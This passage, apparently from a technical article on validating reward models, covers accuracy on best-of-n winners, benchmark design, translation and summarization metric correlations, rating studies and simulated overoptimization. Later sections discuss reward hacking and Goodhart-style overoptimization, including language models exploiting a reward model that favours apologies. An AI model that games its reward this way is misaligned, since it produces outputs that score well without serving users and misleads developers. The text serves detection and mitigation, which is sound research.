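| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 19% |

The match did not hold in two other comparisons, one of them with only 24 prompts. In both, judges with within-prompt correlations of 0.29 achieved about 2% of the possible gain.

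GPT-5 did poorly partly because its scores were coarse. It used only about 20 different values, so 67% of the pairs of answers to the same prompt were tied. A system that selects by score has to choose among tied answers at random. On pairs without ties, GPT-5 agreed with the labels 68% of the time.

GPT-5 could often tell tied answers apart when Landesberg asked it to compare them directly. On 7,000 pairs, direct comparison cut ties from 60% to 4% and raised the share of the possible gain achieved from 21% to 61%. But the pairs included 500 easy ones, and in a small test where GPT-5 compared all four answers to each prompt with one another, direct comparison achieved 69% of the possible gain, compared with 80% for separate scores.

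These figures don't transfer directly to reward models. A trained reward model returns a continuous score, so it rarely produces ties. Also, the labels were stored scores that came with the data, which Landesberg used as given instead of collecting new human ratings.

### One bad answer per prompt

The data set contained a fifth answer to each prompt, which a language model had written to be bad. Including it changed every measure of GPT-5's performance.

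| | Four ordinary answers | With the bad answer |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled correlation | 0.47 | 0.82 |
| Agreement on pairs without ties | 68% | 88% |
| Share of the possible gain | 21% | 67% |

GPT-5 correctly ordered 98% of the pairs that included a bad answer. Only four of the ten pairs for each prompt include a bad answer, but they made up about two-thirds of the untied pairs because GPT-5 gave equal scores to so many ordinary answers. Leaving ties out of an accuracy figure can therefore give more weight to the easiest comparisons.

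The share of the possible gain rose because a random choice now returned the bad answer a fifth of the time. GPT-5 became no better at choosing among the other four.

### Translation metrics

Researchers found similar problems in automatic metrics for translation and summarization. Most of these metrics compare a system's output with a text written by a person. Researchers usually validate a metric by correlating systems' average scores with their average human ratings.

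In 2019 the organizers of an annual machine translation competition found correlations as high as 0.9 across all the systems entered. For seven of 18 language pairs, the correlation fell toward zero or became negative as they narrowed the comparison to the best four systems. *Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) reexamined the data and found that a few unusually bad systems could produce most of a high correlation. The first three columns below give its results for translation from English to German.

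| Metric | All 22 systems | Without the two outliers | u that would explain the fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.35 |
| TER | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.39 |
| chrF | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.38 |
| ESIM | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.36 |
| YiSi-1 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.33 |
| YiSi-2 | 0.92 | −0.01 | None |

The last column applies the Case 2 formula. Mathur and colleagues identified outliers by their human ratings, but correlation is symmetric in its two variables, so the formula also works with u as the ratio of the spreads in human ratings. Removing the same two systems narrows that spread by the same factor for every metric, so if nothing else changed, one value of u should explain the fall in every metric's correlation. It nearly does for five of the six metrics.

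No positive u can explain YiSi-2's drop in correlation from 0.92 to zero. YiSi-2 correctly gave the worst system a low score, but its scores for the other systems had no apparent relation to human ratings. The correlation for another implementation of BLEU fell from 0.92 to 0.42, which would require a u of about 0.2. With only 20 systems, though, chance could explain the difference.

The correlation did not always fall as Mathur and colleagues removed weaker systems. It stayed the same for English to Russian and rose for English to Chinese, although the best systems for both were close to human quality. It fell for English to Kazakh, where the best systems were far from that level. Removing a bad system can also raise the correlation if the metric had scored it too high. For Gujarati to English, BLEU's correlation rose from 0.83 to 0.97.

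Small samples make these patterns hard to interpret. For German to English, BLEU's correlation with human ratings was 1 among the systems ranked second to fifth, but −1 among those ranked first to fourth. Mathur and colleagues calculated correlations for successive groups of four or eight neighboring systems in the ranking and found no consistent trend with quality. They concluded that correlations can drop sharply in any small group of similar systems, partly by chance. This fits range restriction better than the idea that good translations are harder to judge. They also cite a 2019 study of individual sentences in which metrics were better at distinguishing between good translations than between poor ones.

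### Summaries and stories

In *Re-evaluating Evaluation in Text Summarization*, Bhandari, Gour and colleagues (2020) collected summaries of 100 news articles from 25 leading systems. Crowdworkers checked which facts from a human-written summary appeared in each system's summary. As the researchers narrowed the comparison to the best systems, every metric's correlation with these human scores fell, and some correlations became negative.

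The result changed when Bhandari and colleagues separated the 14 systems that write new sentences from the 11 that copy sentences out of the article. ROUGE-2, which counts shared two-word sequences, kept a high correlation among the best systems that write new sentences. Four metrics improved as the comparison narrowed to the best systems that copy. They did no significance tests because they had so few systems.

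In one case, averaging hid a metric's usefulness. Among the systems that copy sentences, MoverScore's correlation with human judgements was only 0.05 when comparing whole systems, but 0.74 when comparing different summaries of the same article. A developer choosing among summaries of one article would need the second figure.

In *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022) compared pairs of systems with similar metric scores. Recent papers typically reported an improvement of 0.5 points on ROUGE-1, which counts shared single words. Kendall's tau between ROUGE-1 and human judgements was 0.45 on one data set and 0.73 on another across all pairs of systems, but only 0.08 and 0.0 for pairs less than 0.5 points apart. In terms of pairwise accuracy, this is a drop from about 73% to 54% on the first data set and from 87% to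 50% on the second.

On the first data set, the narrow range is enough to explain this fall, even if the metrics are no worse at judging good systems. The pairs less than 0.5 points apart were the closest 20%. If scores and human judgements are jointly normal, a metric with 73% accuracy overall should have about 54% on the closest fifth of pairs, which matches what Deutsch and colleagues found. The same calculation predicts 63% for BERTScore, a metric based on a language model's representations of words, while its observed tau of 0.42 corresponds to 71%. With 16 systems, the closest fifth is only 24 pairs, so the standard error is at least nine percentage points. Deutsch and colleagues also caution that there may be too few human judgements to distinguish such similar systems.

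*Of Human Criteria and Automatic Metrics* (Chhun, Colombo and colleagues, 2022) compared automatic metrics with human ratings of stories generated by ten systems. As the weakest systems were removed, correlations for most criteria fell and then recovered, while correlations for relevance to the prompt rose. But the paper reported absolute values, so a correlation that became strongly negative would also look like a recovery. The smallest groups also contained only four systems.

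### How benchmarks choose their candidates

Reward model benchmarks differ in where their answers come from and which comparisons they keep. Four general benchmarks illustrate the choices.

| Benchmark | Candidates | How the designers identify the better answer |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | One preferred and one rejected answer | Labels from existing preference data |
| RewardBench 2 | One correct and three incorrect answers, mostly from 20 language models | Mainly checks of correctness |
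| Preference Proxy Evaluations | Pairs in one part, larger sets of answers in another | Human preference for the pairs, correctness for the larger sets |
| RMB | Pairs and longer lists, with answers from 14 language models | Scores from GPT-4 |

None of the four chooses answers because a reward model scored them highly, so none measures accuracy on winners.

Some of the incorrect answers in RewardBench 2 were produced deliberately. For one group of prompts, language models were told to include subtle factual errors. For another, they answered slightly rewritten prompts, so that their answers would miss the point of the originals. The reward model with the highest overall score was right on 98% of the second group but only 66% of the prompts with a precise constraint, such as avoiding the letter u. The model's average of 84% therefore depends heavily on the mix of prompts.

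Malik and colleagues report that reward models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench. Part of that drop comes from comparing each correct answer with three incorrect answers instead of one, rather than from harder comparisons. If scores are normally distributed with equal spread, a reward model that scores a correct answer above one incorrect answer 90% of the time will score it above all three about 78% of the time. For such a model, the additional incorrect answers would account for 12 of the 20 points.

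*RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) uses answers from language models at the top to the bottom of public leaderboards, which widens the range of quality. GPT-4 scored the answers on a five-point scale, and the researchers narrowed the range by keeping only pairs with scores less than 2.5 points apart, which excludes the easiest comparisons. They also balanced the number of pairs with different score gaps, so the mix doesn't match that of typical pairs. RMB could be easier or harder than a test on typical pairs, depending on whether the widening or the narrowing has the larger effect. A developer could find out by comparing the spread of a reward model's scores on the two tests.

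Zhou and colleagues also report how often a reward model ranks the best answer above every alternative in a list. On helpfulness, Starling-RM-34B was right on 77% of pairs but only 60% of lists, where a single error counts as a failure.

### Ranking reward models

A benchmark can overstate every reward model's accuracy and still rank them correctly. The table applies the tangent rule to three reward models, assuming that scores on the benchmark vary twice as much as scores of typical outputs.

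| Benchmark accuracy | Typical pairs | Pairs of best-of-16 winners |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 82% | 72% |
| 85% | 75% | 66% |
| 80% | 69% | 61% |

The models' ranking could change if the benchmark widened the spread of one model's scores more than another's, or if one model's scores became less reliable among the best outputs.

Malik and colleagues' correlation of 0.87 with best-of-16 results is good evidence that such changes of order are not the norm. Zhou and colleagues also found a positive correlation between RMB scores and best-of-n results, which was stronger for their lists than for their pairs. Most of Malik and colleagues' best-of-16 tasks had answers that a program could check, so their result shows that the benchmark predicts which reward models find correct answers. It is less direct evidence about human preferences.

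The correlation of 0.87 is also higher because Malik and colleagues deliberately included reward models with very different benchmark scores, while a developer usually chooses among the best few. Keeping only the top tenth by benchmark score would give a u of about 0.41, for which Case 2 predicts a correlation of 0.59. The reward model with the higher benchmark score would be the better one in about 84% of pairs from the whole group, but only 70% of pairs from the top tenth.

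Benchmark scores predicted the results of reinforcement learning less well. Malik and colleagues trained language models with 17 different reward models. The lowest-scoring reward models gave worse results, but those with benchmark scores from about 50 to 68 all performed similarly well if they suited the training setup. Some of the highest-scoring reward models did badly because they came from a different base model than the language model being trained. Malik and colleagues found the same pattern with other benchmarks, and they recommend copying the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of using the model itself.

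## Validation designs that can detect the fall

Unlike an employer, a developer can get ratings of the candidates that selection rejected. The developer can therefore measure accuracy after selection, compare it with the formula's prediction, and investigate any difference.

### A driving test open to those who failed the theory

Swedish learner drivers must normally pass a theory test before taking the practical one. For six months in 2006, the Swedish Road Administration let learners at six test centres take the practical test whatever their theory result. Wiberg and Sundström (2009), in *A comparison of two approaches to correction of restriction of range*, used the results to check the Case 2 correction against a group with the full range of scores.

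Of the 2,254 learners, 1,535 had passed the theory test by answering at least 52 of its 65 questions correctly. About 70% of those who passed the theory test also passed the practical test, compared with about 44% of those who failed it. In the practical test, examiners counted the areas of competence in which each driver fell short, so the correlation between this count and theory scores is negative.

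| | Correlation |
|---|---|
| All 2,254 learners | −0.28 |
| The 1,535 who passed the theory test | −0.12 |
| The same 1,535, corrected by Case 2 | −0.24 |

Theory scores had a standard deviation of 6.28 in the whole group and 3.05 among those who passed, so the ratio u was 0.49. When the formula is used as a developer would use it, to predict the correlation in the selected group from the correlation in the whole group, it gives −0.14 among those who passed. The observed correlation was −0.12, less than one standard error away.

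This is good evidence that the narrower range caused most of the fall, but weaker evidence that the relation stayed the same, because the correlation was low to begin with. The estimate of W, the factor for a changed relation, is about 0.85, but sampling error allows anything from about 0.5 to 1.2.

Wiberg and Sundström also filled in the missing practical results with values estimated from the theory scores. This gave a correlation of −0.28, the same as in the full group, but the match may be partly an artifact. If the filled-in values all lie on the regression line, they lack the scatter of real results, and the missing scatter alone would move the corrected correlation from −0.24 to about −0.29.

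### Three kinds of pair

Raters can compare a winner with several kinds of output, and each kind of comparison measures something different. The table gives the expected agreement at n = 16 for the reward model with 75% accuracy on typical pairs, if the only effect of selection is to narrow the range of scores.

| Pair | Question it answers | Expected agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Winner and a random output | Does selection improve the outputs? | 83% |
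| Two winners from separate batches | How accurate is the reward model among selected outputs? | 66% |
| Winner and runner-up from one batch | Was the final choice right? | 63% |

Developers often report the comparison with a random output, which gives the most flattering figure and can hide serious problems. In the earlier example where quality falls as scores rise above 1.5, accuracy on winner pairs is 43%, yet the winner of 16 outputs would still beat a random output about 74% of the time. Most of that advantage comes from rejecting poor outputs, which the reward model still does well.

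The random output should be a fresh draw. If the developer picks it from the fifteen outputs that scored below the winner, its score is lower on average than a typical output's, and the expected agreement rises from 83% to 86%.

The winner and runner-up are the hardest to tell apart because their scores are close, about half a standard deviation apart on average. Comparing them needs only one batch per prompt. It also measures how much quality the developer would lose by returning the runner-up, for instance because it is shorter. If only the range has narrowed, the average loss is about a third of a standard deviation.

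None of these measures covers the whole ranking. Zhao and Jun (2026) point out in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* that a reward model can identify the best of three responses and still rank the other two in the wrong order. That error is harmless in best-of-3 but not in reinforcement learning, which uses every output's score.

A developer comparing two reward models can save ratings by choosing pairs of outputs on which the models disagree, because when both prefer the same output, the rater's choice counts equally for or against both. *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, a 2026 paper, uses its whole labelling budget on the pairs with the largest disagreement. This ranks reward models efficiently, but accuracy on such unusual pairs does not estimate accuracy on typical or selected ones.

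### Ratings at four levels of selection

A developer who wants to see how accuracy changes with selection can collect human ratings at n = 1, 4, 16 and 64 on the same prompts:

1. Take several hundred prompts from real use and draw 128 outputs to each. Split them into two batches of 64.
2. In each batch, take the first output, the highest-scoring of the first four, the highest-scoring of the first sixteen, and the highest-scoring of all 64. Each prompt now supplies one pair for every level.
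3. Draw one more output to each prompt, to serve as the random opponent.
4. Shuffle the pairs from all levels together, put the two outputs in random order, and hide both the scores and the value of n from the raters.
5. Have several people rate each pair independently.

Using the same prompts at every selection level keeps differences in prompt difficulty from looking like an effect of selection. Shuffling the pairs does the same for differences between raters. If raters judged all the typical pairs in the first week and all the best-of-64 pairs in the fourth, practice or boredom could change the results.

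Because the levels share outputs, the same output sometimes wins at more than one level. For example, the winner of 64 is among the first 16 a quarter of the time. When both outputs in a pair are the same at two levels, one set of ratings can be used for both levels.

The developer can also use the two batches to test directly whether to increase n, by pairing the winner of 64 samples from one batch with the winner of 16 from the other. If only the range has narrowed, raters should prefer the winner of 64 about 64% of the time. A result near 50% would mean that the extra samples add nothing.

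### The score-gap test

The tangent rule relies on bell curves and a straight line. A developer with ratings of both typical and selected pairs can make a more direct prediction, which uses only the gaps between scores:

1. For each typical pair, record the gap between the two scores and whether the rater preferred the higher-scoring output.
2. Fit a curve that gives the chance of agreement at each gap. It should start at 50% for a gap of zero.
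3. For each winner pair, find its gap on the curve and read off the chance of agreement.
4. Average these chances. The result is the accuracy to expect on winner pairs if a given gap means the same among winners as among typical outputs.
5. Compare this prediction with the raters' actual agreement on the winner pairs.

The table shows the calculation for the reward model with 75% accuracy and n = 16. Gaps are in standard deviations of typical scores. The last column is an example of a changed relation, in which the line is flatter at high scores and overall accuracy on winner pairs is 60%.

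| Score gap | Share of typical pairs | Share of winner pairs | Agreement on typical pairs | Agreement on winner pairs, flatter line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.5 | 28% | 50% | 57% | 54% |
| 0.5 to 1 | 24% | 32% | 70% | 62% |
| 1 to 2 | 32% | 17% | 84% | 71% |
| Over 2 | 16% | 1% | 96% | 82% |

If we weight the agreement on typical pairs at each gap by the share of winner pairs with that gap, we get 66%, the same as the tangent rule gives. In the flatter case, agreement is lower at every gap, so the narrower range cannot explain the whole fall.

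A logistic curve is convenient for step 2. *WildReward* (2026) fits one to its reward model's score gaps, and the resulting probabilities differ from observed accuracy by less than three percentage points on average. Accuracy also rises steadily as the paper discards pairs with small gaps.

Fitting one curve to all the pairs is safer than calculating agreement for each range of score gaps. *PriorProof* (2026), which scores the novelty of mathematical proofs, compares its scores with the majority of three raters on 76 pairs, divided into four groups by score gap. Agreement is 63%, 58%, 74% and 84%, from the smallest gaps to the largest. Each group has only 19 pairs, so the 95% interval for the first figure runs from 41% to 81%, and the dip in the second group is well within sampling error.

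Using one curve for all prompts can cause a false alarm if the same score gap corresponds to different accuracy on different prompts. Suppose the reward model is 75% accurate on every prompt, but its scores are spread twice as widely on half of them. A large gap among winners then usually comes from a prompt with widely spread scores, where a gap of that size corresponds to lower accuracy. The pooled curve would therefore predict an accuracy more than one percentage point too high. Dividing each gap by the standard deviation of typical scores for that prompt fixes the problem in this example and requires no raters.

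### A changed relation or noisier raters

A shortfall in the score-gap test can mean that the relation between score and quality has changed, or that raters find selected outputs harder to judge. Repeated ratings of the same pairs help distinguish these two causes.

In the earlier example, a single rater's reliability is 0.60 on typical outputs. If the reward model agrees with raters on 60% of best-of-16 winner pairs instead of the predicted 66%, how often two raters agree with each other depends on the reason for the shortfall.

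| Why accuracy is 60% instead of 66% | Two raters agree on winner pairs |
|---|---|
| Raters have become noisier | 55% |
| The line relating quality to score has become flatter | 59% |
| Quality varies more for reasons the score misses | 77% |

If only the range had changed, two raters would agree on 62% of winner pairs. Agreement well above that level points to a real failure of the reward model, because the raters can see differences that its scores don't reflect. A flatter line is harder to recognize because it leaves smaller differences in quality among the winners, so raters agree less often even though they are as careful as before. Telling 59% from 55% would take about 1,300 pairs, each rated by two people.

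Rater noise alone could lower accuracy to 60% only if its variance more than tripled. A developer can check for this by showing some raters the same pairs again a week later and counting how often they change their minds. The developer can also have many people rate a smaller set of pairs. Averaging their ratings removes most of the noise, so if the shortfall in accuracy remains, noisy raters are not the cause.

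### When another model chose the outputs

The score-gap test assumes that the tested reward model also selected the outputs. If another model selected them, the line relating ratings to the tested model's scores is flatter. In the earlier example of two models whose scores correlate at 0.8, the test would predict an accuracy three percentage points too high, and a developer could mistake the difference between predicted and measured accuracy for a change in the relation between ratings and scores.

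The simplest solution is to use the tested model to select the winners. If the outputs come from a live product and this is impossible, the developer can score them with both models and fit the chance of agreement as a function of both models' score gaps. This works because selection depended only on the other model's scores, so winners with a given pair of scores are still a random sample of the outputs with those scores. The method requires the selecting model's scores for every output, which is a good reason to store them.

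### How many pairs to rate

The number of pairs needed depends mostly on the size of the difference. The figures below are for 80% power and 5% significance, so a study with the listed number of pairs would detect a difference of the stated size four times in five, and would falsely detect one time in twenty when there is no difference.

| Comparison | Pairs needed |
|---|---|
| Winner of 16 beats a random output 83% of the time, not 50% | about 20 |
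| Winner of 64 beats winner of 16 64% of the time, not 50% | about 100 |
| Accuracy is 75% on typical pairs and 66% on winner pairs | about 400 of each |
| Accuracy on winner pairs is 60%, not the predicted 66% | about 500 |
| Accuracy on winner pairs is 63%, not the predicted 66% | about 2,000 |
| Accuracy is 66% on best-of-16 pairs and 64% on best-of-64 pairs | about 9,000 of each |

For a comparison with a fixed prediction, the calculation is:

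pairs = (1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)))² / (p₀ − p₁)²

Here p₀ is the predicted accuracy and p₁ is the accuracy the study should be able to detect. With p₀ = 0.66 and p₁ = 0.60, the numerator is 1.80 and the denominator is 0.0036, which gives 500.

Twenty ratings can show that selection helps, but it takes hundreds to find out whether the reward model has lost accuracy on the outputs it selects. A developer with a small budget should therefore expect a favorable result whether or not accuracy has fallen. The last row shows that trying to detect the fall between neighboring levels of selection is impractical. Ratings at several levels are still useful because the developer can compare them all with their predicted values at once.

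The predicted 66% also has sampling error because the developer estimates the curve from rated typical pairs. If the developer uses 1,000 typical pairs to estimate the curve, the study needs about 580 winner pairs instead of 500.

These numbers also apply only when every pair comes from a different prompt. A reward model handles some prompts better than others, so it tends to get pairs from the same prompt right or wrong together. If m pairs come from each prompt and their outcomes have correlation ρ, the sampling variance is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. For a reward model that is 90% accurate on half of the prompts and 60% accurate on the rest, ρ is 0.12. In that case, 500 pairs give about the same precision as 340 independent pairs if they come from 100 prompts with five pairs each, and about the same as 150 if they come from 25 prompts with twenty pairs each.

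The bootstrap is a standard way to allow for this. The developer randomly draws as many prompts as the original set has, with replacement, keeps all of each prompt's pairs, and repeats the whole analysis, including fitting the curve. The spread of the results over a thousand repetitions estimates the sampling error. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski resample prompts this way when they measure the quality of selected outputs, and they redo the selection in every resample. In their training experiment they also resample the training runs, so the intervals include variation between runs.

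### A second model in place of the raters

Testing very strict selection with human raters is expensive, because each increase in strictness takes many more samples and the differences between levels are small. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) avoided this expense by using a large "gold" reward model, with 6 billion parameters, in place of human raters. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs, marking the one it scored higher as preferred. The study used 90,000 of these labels to train smaller "proxy" reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.

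The researchers then optimized against a proxy and recorded the gold score of the results. They measured the amount of optimization by d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting model. For best-of-n, the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so d is 1.35 at n = 16, 1.78 at n = 64 and 3.16 at n = 60,000. The average gold score followed these curves:

best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

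reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model and the method. In the best-of-n curve, α is the slope at the start and β sets how quickly the curve bends down. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), and past that point more samples make the outputs worse. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it still fit when they tested it up to n = 60,000.

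β gives a useful check on range restriction. For the reward model with 75% accuracy, average quality divided by d is 0.91 at n = 4, 0.92 at n = 16 and 0.93 at n = 64. Quality therefore rises almost exactly in proportion to d when only the range narrows, and β is close to zero. A clearly positive β is evidence of a changed relation. Gao and colleagues interpret it in much the same way. They attribute β mostly to extremal Goodhart, and the gap between the starting slopes of the proxy and gold scores to regressional Goodhart.

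β fell smoothly as the proxies grew larger. More training data also helped, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence. Reinforcement learning needed a far larger divergence than best-of-n for the same gain, so d cannot compare the two methods.

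Later studies made the setup more realistic or more extreme. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, reversed 25% of the gold labels to imitate disagreement between people. They needed about 700 hours on a high-end graphics processor to generate and score 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, so reaching extreme scores can take a lot of computation even without human raters.

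Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 prompts. They trained proxies on M comparisons, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000. The best gold score that best-of-n could reach rose in line with √(ln M), which increases only from 2.5 to 3.6 over that range. A formula with ln M fitted the smallest proxies almost as well, but growth in proportion to M or √M clearly did not fit. The pattern was similar in runs with noisy labels drawn from the Bradley–Terry model, which reversed 34% of the preferences. This noise is more realistic than reversing labels at random because it mostly affects close pairs.

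The method also exposes a poor reward model that looks good by its own scores. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) compares three reward models in best-of-n selection with up to 405 samples. Of the three, the ordinary Bradley–Terry model gives its selected outputs the highest normalized scores, but the gold model scores those outputs lowest.

A gold model is more consistent than people are, so the simulation cannot show whether raters find selected outputs harder to judge. The gold model may also share weaknesses with the proxies. Gao and colleagues used versions of GPT-3 for both, and they warn that correlation between reward models could limit how well the results transfer. They also note that their setup leaves out any mismatch between what labelers choose and what people really want. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences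 to future work. The simulated curves are good evidence about the general shape of the problem, but finding the value of n at which a particular product starts to get worse requires human ratings.

### More responses to each prompt

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, used simulated raters to find which accuracy tests best predict the result of optimization. They trained ten reward models on the same data with different shares of the labels reversed. Each model served as the gold model with the other nine as proxies, which made 90 pairs. For each pair, they measured how much of the gain from optimizing against the gold model a developer would get by optimizing against the proxy instead.

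The rank correlation between accuracy and this result was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for reinforcement learning. Even among proxies with nearly the same accuracy, the gold score kept rising as n grew for some, but peaked and fell for others.

Testing on five responses per prompt instead of two improved the prediction slightly. For best-of-n, the rank correlation rose from 0.64 to between 0.65 and 0.68, depending on the measure of agreement. With a fixed total number of responses, using more responses per prompt was generally better than using more prompts, although the advantage shrank as the test grew.

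The advice to take each pair from a different prompt suits a budget that limits comparisons rather than responses. Ten responses make five pairs if each prompt gets two, and twenty pairs if each prompt gets five. The twenty pairs are more useful, even though they are correlated. When the researchers instead fixed the number of human comparisons, extra responses per prompt still helped with best-of-n, but the benefit soon ran out on a small budget. The extra responses helped little with reinforcement learning. A developer who pays raters by the comparison should therefore spread the pairs over many prompts.

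The best test pairs also depended on how the developer would use the reward model. Accuracy on pairs of middling and poor responses was the best predictor of best-of-n results. For reinforcement learning, accuracy on pairs of excellent and middling responses predicted results better, probably because training pushes outputs further up the scale. These findings apply to ranking reward models, and pairs of poor responses still cannot replace winner pairs for measuring accuracy among selected outputs.

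The choice of prompts also mattered. When Wen, Lou and colleagues used best-of-n on mathematics problems, the results correlated at 0.61 with reward model accuracy on mathematics prompts and at 0.24 to 0.34 with accuracy on other kinds of prompt. They also found that the average calibration error, the gap between predicted and actual accuracy, had little relation to the results. A good fit to typical pairs in step 2 of the score-gap test therefore does not by itself show that a reward model will be accurate on selected outputs.

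The study's ten reward models all started from the same language model and differed only in how many labels were wrong. Real reward models also differ in training data and design, so the study may understate how much their results vary at the same accuracy. Of the eight strong reward models that suited Malik and colleagues' training setup, the one with the lowest benchmark score produced the best language model, by a narrow margin.

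The choice of statistic can hide weak agreement between a benchmark and best-of-n results. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) compares its ranking of reward models with their ranking by best-of-n performance. The agreement is 0.92 out of 1 on one common measure of ranking quality, but the ordinary rank correlation is only 0.26.

In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) trained language models with different reward models, then collected human preferences between the trained models' responses on a public platform. They consider this test the gold standard but too expensive for routine use, so they used its results to find cheaper measures that predict the same outcomes.

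### What these designs miss

Human ratings cannot reveal an error that the raters share with the reward model, such as a preference for a confident tone. Adding more AI judges doesn't necessarily help either. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that errors the judges share about particular responses can change which response wins. To find shared errors, a developer needs a check that doesn't depend on the same impressions, such as a program that tests the answers or a review by experts with enough time to verify the facts.

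Rare failures are difficult to sample. Suppose the reward model gives an extremely high score to one terrible output in 10,000. With 500 prompts and two batches of 64 outputs per prompt, about six such outputs would turn up, and almost all of them would be selected as the best in their batch. They would affect little more than 1% of the best-of-64 pairs, too few to notice in an accuracy figure. A failure with a frequency of one in a million would probably not appear, but reinforcement learning could still make it common. Reading the few highest-scoring outputs in the study takes little time and is more likely to reveal a rare failure than any average.

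In reinforcement learning, the language model also keeps changing, so earlier ratings go out of date. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. Language models can exploit this for as long as the reward model stays fixed. The paper proposes updating the reward model along with the language model, but then any validation result soon goes out of date too.

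### When to repeat the validation

A developer should repeat the validation whenever a change could alter which outputs win or how raters judge them. Retraining the reward model is such a change, even with the same settings. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that two such runs disagreed on the order of 15% to 19% of pairs of outputs for the same prompt. It is equally important to repeat the validation for a new version of the language model, a different mix of prompts, or an n larger than any tested. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, a 2025 paper, notes that evaluation problems get worse as the systems being evaluated improve, so a reward model that was adequate last year may not distinguish this year's outputs.

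During reinforcement learning, the developer can save checkpoints and ask people to rate pairs of outputs from each. The score-gap test can still warn of a problem, using the curve from before training. A shortfall is harder to interpret than in best-of-n, because training can change outputs in ways that the score doesn't capture. Between rounds of rating, the developer can monitor the scores. If the average score rises above nearly all the scores in the last validation, the reward model is scoring outputs in a range where nobody has checked its accuracy.

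Gao and colleagues calculated how much regular retraining with fresh labels could help. If the developer divides the same total distance d into k equal stages, retrains the reward model before each, and α and β stay the same, the final gold score is:

gold score = d × (α − β × ln d + β × ln k)

The gain from retraining is therefore β × d × ln k. This is zero when β is zero, so under these assumptions fresh labels correct for a changed relation but not for the ordinary overstatement from regression to the mean. The researchers expect the formula to fail when the stages are very short.

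Repeated validation can mislead. A developer who tests every week at 5% significance has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm in twenty weeks, so it makes sense to confirm an alarm on new prompts before replacing the reward model. Choosing among reward models on a single test set leads to the opposite error, an accuracy estimate that is too high. If ten equally good models each have a standard error of two percentage points on the same 500 winner pairs, the best result will overstate the true accuracy by up to about three points. This is the optimizer's curse again, applied to reward models instead of outputs, and the chosen model needs a final test on pairs that weren't used to choose it.
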